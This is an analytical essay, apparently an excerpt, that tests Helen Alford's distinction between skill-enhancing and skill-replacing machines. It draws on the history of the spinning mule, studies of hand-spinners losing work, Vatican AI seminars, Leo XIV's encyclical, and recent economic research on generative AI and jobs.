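The story of the spinning machines appears in all three interviews from 2020 and 2023. In Cernuzio's version, two machines on display in the Science Museum in London look the same, but one made human skill more productive while the other removed it, for factory owners who wanted to pay workers as little as possible. Alford told de Carvalho that a skilled spinner developed the first in the 1770s and professional engineers developed the second in the 1830s for "the big capitalists". She said the machines were equally productive at first, but investors chose the one that anybody could operate. Marroni names Richard Roberts as the engineer behind the second machine, and in his version even a monkey could have used it.

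Later in her conversation with de Carvalho, Alford called the first machine a "spinning jenny", but she almost certainly had the spinning mule in mind. James Hargreaves invented the jenny, which spun several threads at once, in 1764. Samuel Crompton built the mule in 1779, according to the Linda Hall Library. Crompton also fits Alford's description of a skilled spinner. Age of Revolution's *Crompton's spinning mule* recounts that he spun yarn as a boy to help support his family after his father died. He had also worked on a jenny and knew its defects well, according to *The Steam Revolution* (2021), and this connection may explain the mix-up.

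Roberts's machine makes the identification more certain. It was a "self-acting", or automatic, version of Crompton's mule. Roberts patented it in 1825 and patented an improved version in 1830. Crompton's mule and Roberts's version would look alike to a museum visitor.

A mule carries a row of spindles on a wheeled carriage. As the carriage rolls out, it draws out the fibres and the spindles twist them into yarn, which winds onto the spindles as the carriage rolls back. On Crompton's mule, the spinner moved the carriage and controlled the winding by hand. Mill owners added water power in 1790 and steam in 1795, but the spinner still had to do part of this work until Roberts automated it. Grace's Guide's *Richard Roberts* says the goal was a machine that could mass-produce yarn without the constant intervention of a highly skilled operator, so Alford is right about the purpose of the design.

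Her claim that the machines were equally productive is harder to assess. She gave no figures, and mules had changed in the fifty years between Crompton's machine and Roberts's. Better gearing and metal rollers had allowed one person to work more than a hundred spindles, and some later mules had over 1,300. A fair test would compare Roberts's machine with the power-assisted mules of the 1820s, not with Crompton's original. Even if output was the same, an owner who expected to hire cheaper workers would have had a reason to buy the self-acting mule.

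### The spinners who kept their jobs

The economic historian William Lazonick found in a 1979 article on the self-acting mule that adult men generally kept their position in the Lancashire mills. The owners did not get a machine that anybody could run. The man in charge, now called a minder, usually ran a pair of mules with two boys, known as piecers, who joined broken threads. Minders were well paid by factory standards, and most were still men even though the machine had taken over the heaviest physical work.

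Lazonick attributed this mainly to relations between workers and employers. The minder recruited and supervised the piecers so the mill owner didn't have to, and the spinners' unions defended the minder's position. Mary Freifeld, another historian, argued in 1986 that the self-acting mule still required real skill to run.

The disagreement affects Alford's argument. If Freifeld is right, Roberts failed to take the skill out of the job, and the example shows only what the owners wanted. On Lazonick's account, the machine may have removed much of the skill, but it did not determine who ran it or what they earned. Both accounts count against the idea that anyone could operate it. Lazonick's also partly supports Alford's belief that people are not powerless against a machine's design, though the spinners kept their position through organisation and their usefulness to the owners, without a human-centred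 machine.

Crompton's mule, Alford's example of a machine that served the spinner, also served some spinners better than others. *The Creation of a Gendered Division of Labor in Mule Spinning*, published in 2024, examines the business records of Samuel Oldknow, a manufacturer of fine cotton, from 1788 to 1792, when mules were still hand-powered and had not yet moved into factories. Spinning had been women's work, but the mule shifted it to men, mainly because the larger machines took strength to operate. These machines also made it easier to spin the finest yarns, which earned the highest piece rates. *The Creation of a Gendered Division of Labor in Mule Spinning* finds no sign that Oldknow paid women less for the same work. Women earned less because they could not as easily operate the machines best suited to the highest-paid yarns.

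### The women who lost their spinning

Most of those women worked at home on spinning wheels and had never used a mule. They lived in villages all over Britain and fitted the work around the harvest and their children. The economic historians Humphries and Schneider estimated in 2018 that Britain may have needed more than 500,000 full-time spinners by 1750, which made hand-spinning the country's largest manufacturing job. Jennies, water-powered frames and mules then destroyed that work. Factory pay in the 1790s was about twice what hand spinners had typically earned over the century, but there were far fewer factory jobs, and most were too far away for a woman with a family in Suffolk or Devon.

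According to Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, hand-spinning employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8% of the British population. In 1851 the new factory spinning jobs employed less than 1%, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Output per worker had risen more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830, and demand for yarn could not keep up. The extra yarn created work for handloom weavers, but they were mostly men in the northern textile districts.

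No national unemployment figures exist for the period, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources, including travellers' surveys from around 1770 and the replies of 1,563 parishes to a government inquiry in 1834. In 34% of those parishes, women could find little or only irregular work, and in 14% they could find none. Among places that appeared in both the earlier and the later surveys, more than 40% had women spinning around 1770. By the 1830s nobody reported any spinning there, and half the places had little or irregular work for women.

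These sources can't show how many women the machines put out of work. Some women found other jobs, and Humphries and Schneider note that farms were also hiring fewer people. But several parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it, and there were clearly too few factory jobs to replace the spinning work. Schneider calls the case atypical because spinning employed so many people and productivity rose so fast, so it shows how bad displacement can get but is a poor guide to the usual effect of a new machine.

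The timing complicates Alford's argument. Job losses had reached the hundreds of thousands by the early nineteenth century, before Roberts's first patent. The machines responsible included Crompton's mule, her model of technology that makes human skill more productive. The mule did make its operator's skill more productive, but this was part of the reason for the job losses, because one man working a hundred spindles could spin as much as dozens of women had at their wheels.

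Her distinction between the two kinds of design still holds for the person using the machine. Crompton's mule needed a skilled spinner, and Roberts designed his to need a less skilled one, whatever happened afterwards in the mills. But a machine designed to use its operator's skill can still put other workers out of a job. If a translator with a well-designed AI tool can do the work of five, she may enjoy her job more than ever, while the other four will have to find other work unless demand for translation grows a great deal.

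## Her argument and the evidence on jobs, 2025 and 2026

Alford's Academy held two meetings on AI in 2025, and work was a topic at both. The first was a two-day workshop in March at the Casina Pio IV, the Academy's villa in the Vatican gardens. The programme, *Artificial Intelligence, Justice, and Democracy* (Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, 2025), lists Alford twice, giving a welcome and leading a panel on misinformation. Molly Kinder, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution in Washington, led the session on the dignity of work.

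Kinder (2025), in *The unexpected visionary*, recounts what she told the workshop. She hoped that AI would extend people's abilities, as a bicycle extends their legs, and that it might help workers with little education, who had mostly not benefited from earlier technology. She feared that it would replace office clerks in rich countries and call-centre staff in India and the Philippines. She also feared that the remaining jobs would get worse, with more surveillance and more work packed into each hour, though she granted that nobody yet had good evidence on this for the newest AI.

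Much of this is close to Alford's position. So is the participants' claim, in their joint statement, that the future of work depends partly on whether AI is "designed with and for workers". But Kinder was speaking for herself, and the joint statement represents the whole group rather than Alford alone.

About fifty people came to the same villa on 16 and 17 October for a seminar called "Digital Rerum Novarum", after Leo XIII's encyclical. Alford gave opening remarks alongside Cardinal Peter Turkson, the Academy's chancellor, and Paolo Carozza, a law professor who helped organise the event. Notre Dame Law School's *Notre Dame Faculty Contribute to Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence at the Vatican* (2025) lists AI and work among the seminar's main themes, but does not report what Alford said.

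In *Pope Leo's AI Moment*, Turner quotes another speaker, the bioethicist Cory Andrew Labrecque, who said the Church would first ask whether a tool replaces "invaluable human acts" or assists them. Carozza, also a speaker, told Turner that the Church's principles were sound but too general to apply easily to new technology. Alford's criteria for the lathe partly address that complaint, since an engineer can check a machine against them. The participants signed a statement calling for AI to stay safe and under human control. Carozza thought it useful, but he noted that there were already many statements on AI and hoped the pope would issue one that drew them together.

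### Leo XIV on work and power

In May 2026 Leo XIV issued *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on human dignity in the age of AI. He objects to the way powerful people are developing the technology. According to a profile of Alford published in August 2026 by UCLy, the Catholic university in Lyon, Leo sees a culture of power and domination behind this development and wants to "disarm" AI.

Alford also thinks the wrong people are setting the direction of AI, but she explains this more in terms of incentives. In her account, investors pay for one kind of machine, and nobody gives the engineers any other objective. Her explanation is easier to act on, because a government or a pension fund can change what it pays for more readily than anyone can change a culture.

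Leo also warns that people may become subservient to technology, which he regards as a new form of enslavement. This resembles Alford's complaint that society has to adapt to the machine. UCLy says her work helped shape changes under both Francis and Leo, but gives no example from the encyclical. John Paul II warned in 1981 that mechanisation could make a person the machine's slave, so Leo and Alford could both have taken the idea from him.

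The encyclical's fourth chapter deals with work. *Magnifica Humanitas*, a Catholic Stand essay on the letter, lists the chapter's subjects as the value of work, the worker's dignity, unemployment, fair pay and an economy that values dignity. In paragraph 112 Leo rejects the idea that a full life means "having more". Alford would agree, since she denies that a good wage makes up for a degrading job. They may differ on unemployment. Leo treats it as a problem, whereas Alford suggested in 2001 that a shrinking need for workers could free people for other things, and told de Carvalho in 2023 that new technologies had always created jobs as well as destroying them.

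In paragraph 98, Leo says that AI systems are "cultivated" more than built, and that even their makers only partly understand them. This is a problem for Alford's argument, which starts from the premise that people can control technology because they create it. The premise holds for a lathe, whose designer knows what each part does. But a company that trains a chatbot can't predict how it will answer every customer, even though the company chooses the data and the goals.

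Two of Alford's criteria, transparency and minimum shock, also become hard to meet, because a worker cannot see how the chatbot reaches an answer or reliably predict what the answer will be. An engineer could still limit what the chatbot is allowed to do and let the worker overrule it. People can also control whether a company releases a system. But this control is looser than her comparison with culture and science suggests, and she would need to say how much control is enough.

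### Stopping AI and pausing it

UCLy published its profile of Alford to announce her keynote lecture at the opening of its academic year on 15 October 2026. According to the profile, she believes there is no turning back from AI, so the question is what purpose it should serve rather than whether to "stop" it. In December 2024 she said on the bishops' podcast that a pause in AI development would be a very good thing.

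The UCLy profile is weak evidence that she had changed her mind, because the sentence about stopping AI is UCLy's paraphrase and some of the quotations around it repeat her 2023 interview with de Carvalho. The profile is also careless in places, as when it says Francis appointed her to the Angelicum, where she had taught since the 1990s.

The two positions are compatible, because someone who wants a pause expects development to start again, preferably in a better direction, and can also think that giving up AI for good is impossible or undesirable. The phrase "no turning back" fits less well with her belief that people control technology, because a society with enough power to make every major company pause could probably also ban some systems permanently.

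### A tool that helped the beginners

The best evidence that AI can make skill more productive comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support workers, many of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the economists could compare workers who had it with those still waiting for it. The assistant followed each conversation and suggested replies, which the worker could send, edit or ignore.

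Workers using the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The gains went mainly to less experienced and less skilled staff, who improved by about 30%. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their answers fell a little.

The pattern makes sense, because the software had learned from the company's records which replies worked and spread its best workers' habits to everyone else. Cooley had complained that the program for a computer-controlled lathe takes over the turner's knowledge. In this case other workers gained the knowledge, which is kinder, but the company now owned a copy of it. The economists pointed out that the top performers received no extra pay for supplying that knowledge.

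The study did not use the six dimensions of work that Alford took from Rauner and colleagues, but trying three of them on the assistant is a useful exercise:

- **Qualification.** The assistant does well for beginners. When it went down, people who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they had learned something. Experts had little to learn from it.
- **Responsibility and control flexibility.** Workers followed a little under 40% of the suggestions, which means they were still using their judgement. A manager could take that freedom away by setting a target for acceptance, without changing a line of the software.
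- **Stress control.** Customers became more polite and asked for a manager less often. But the economists did not measure how tired or pressed the workers felt, and solving more problems an hour may also mean dealing with more angry people in a day.

On this rough scoring, the assistant is a fair example of human-centred technology, at least for a new recruit. Alford said in 2023 that investors had not funded the human-centred path, but this company had paid for something quite close to it, presumably because it was profitable.

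Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond measured what happened to people who had the tool. Their design could not show how many others the company would have hired, so the study can't settle what happens to the number of jobs. If each worker resolves 15% more problems an hour and customers have no more problems than before, the company needs about 13% fewer hours of work. But it might instead answer more questions, or lower its prices and sell more software.

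### The people who were never hired

In another study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined hiring using records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with or do, then tracked employment by age. In the November 2025 version, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to the least exposed ones since generative AI came into wide use. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Pay had hardly changed.

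The economists compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm at the same time, because a firm that loses a big contract will hire fewer people of every kind. They also found that the result did not depend on technology companies, which had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Some other change, such as a general move towards hiring experienced staff, could still have affected young people in the more exposed jobs.

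Employment fell mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. The economists did not find the same decline where people mainly use it to learn or to improve their own work. This supports Alford's belief that the kind of AI matters. But some tasks may be easier to hand over completely, in which case the difference comes from the work itself and better-designed AI would not remove it.

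Customer service is one of the occupations where employers have been hiring fewer young people, a group that includes the beginners whom the assistant helped most. Both results can be true, because a company may need fewer new staff even if its newest staff improve fastest with AI.

Kinder had heard the same worry from Hollywood writers. In Brookings' *The moral dimension of AI for work and workers* (2025), she describes a television writers' room of ten or twelve people, from someone in a first job to the person running the show. If software can produce a draft, the studio may want only the experienced writer who can fix it. In twenty years the studio would need experienced writers but would have trained very few, even though nobody in the example had lost skill or got a worse job.

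The payroll figures show why a worker's experience of a good tool is an incomplete test, though they don't measure how many jobs AI removed. Alford's criteria protect people who work with the machine, so they don't cover people who are never hired.

### When the software can do the whole job

Every kind of augmentation leaves part of the task to a person. The support assistant suggested a reply, and a worker decided whether to send it. AI agents, which carry out a task from start to finish, can read the complaint, check the account, issue the refund and write to the customer. If they do this well, no part of the task is left in which software could extend the support worker's skill. She might handle the cases the agent gets wrong, but there will be fewer of these as the agent improves, and she will have less practice with ordinary cases.

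Competition makes this harder to resist. Suppose one bookkeeping firm gives its thirty bookkeepers an excellent tool that leaves the decisions to them, while a rival has AI agents do the books and keeps three people for the difficult accounts. If clients can't tell the difference, the rival can charge less, and the first firm will have to copy it or close. In 2001 Alford accepted that a firm in real danger could put survival first until the danger passed. In this case the danger would not pass, because the rival could keep charging less.

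The leading AI companies are also aiming at this result. Kinder told the March workshop that the companies' goal of building AI that surpasses people at nearly all work conflicts directly with Catholic teaching on why people need to work. Catholic Stand makes a related criticism of Leo's encyclical. It describes the encyclical's account of work as true and necessary but stuck in "the categories of 1891 and 1981". The criticism has some force, because a rule about fair wages does not help someone whom no employer needs.

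Thomas Kochan, who studies industrial relations at MIT, has spent much of his career arguing that employers have more choice than this. He often cites General Motors, which spent tens of billions of dollars on robots and other automation in the 1980s and got poor results. NUMMI, its joint venture with Toyota in California, used simpler equipment and rehired many workers from a GM plant that had closed on the same site. It did better on productivity and quality, because managers organised the work around teams and listened to what the workers knew. Kochan concludes that workers should have a say from the start, when a company decides what problem the technology should solve.

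NUMMI is good evidence that replacing people can be a mistake even for a firm that cares only about money. But the robots of the 1980s were clumsy, and GM needed people to make up for their shortcomings. Workers competing with an AI agent that does the whole job well are in a different position. The work at NUMMI was also unlike a craftsman's, because workers repeated short, tightly standardised tasks, although they helped set the standards. Rauner and colleagues would have given it a lower score for time.

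So the reply has to rely less on productivity and more on who makes the decision. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on AI, though not a ban, and Kinder regards their contract as a rare case of workers shaping their industry's future. The writers had a strong union, but she and her colleagues found that as few as 1% of workers are unionized in the occupations most exposed to generative AI.

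Kinder lists other arrangements, including German works councils and the Nordic practice of bargaining for a whole sector. Sector-wide bargaining addresses the problem of competition most directly. If every bookkeeping firm in a country has to keep a trained person responsible for each account, the rival with three employees can't undercut the others by dropping that person. Domestic firms can still lose clients to a firm abroad, and clients will pay more for a person whose work they may not value. By September 2026 Kinder had moved on to building such policy responses as the founding chief executive of the Breakwater Initiative, according to the Catholic Standard's *At Georgetown University dialogue* (2026).

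Designers can also build AI that helps workers without replacing them more easily in some jobs than in others. Kinder's best example is a home care worker, who is badly paid and does mostly physical work. With AI to translate, coach her and supply medical knowledge, she could become a real member of the clinical team. An AI agent can't lift a patient out of bed, so it would add to what she does without replacing her, until robots can do the lifting too. Kinder finds that little investment goes into tools like this, and Alford makes the same complaint about investors.

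Ownership would matter most if AI agents took over most paid work. If the bookkeepers owned their firm, they could vote to bring in the agents, share the profits and work two days a week. They would keep their income but lose the chance to use their skill at work. People with no share in such a firm would need the basic income that Alford favoured in 2001.

Kinder doubts that a basic income could replace what work provides, such as a sense of competence and of being useful to others. Alford could answer that unpaid care, which her broad definition of work includes, can provide these too. Kinder accepts that AI could free people for this kind of life, but only with far-reaching changes in how a society distributes its wealth. The money would have to come largely from taxing the companies that own the AI agents, and they would have a strong incentive to oppose the tax.
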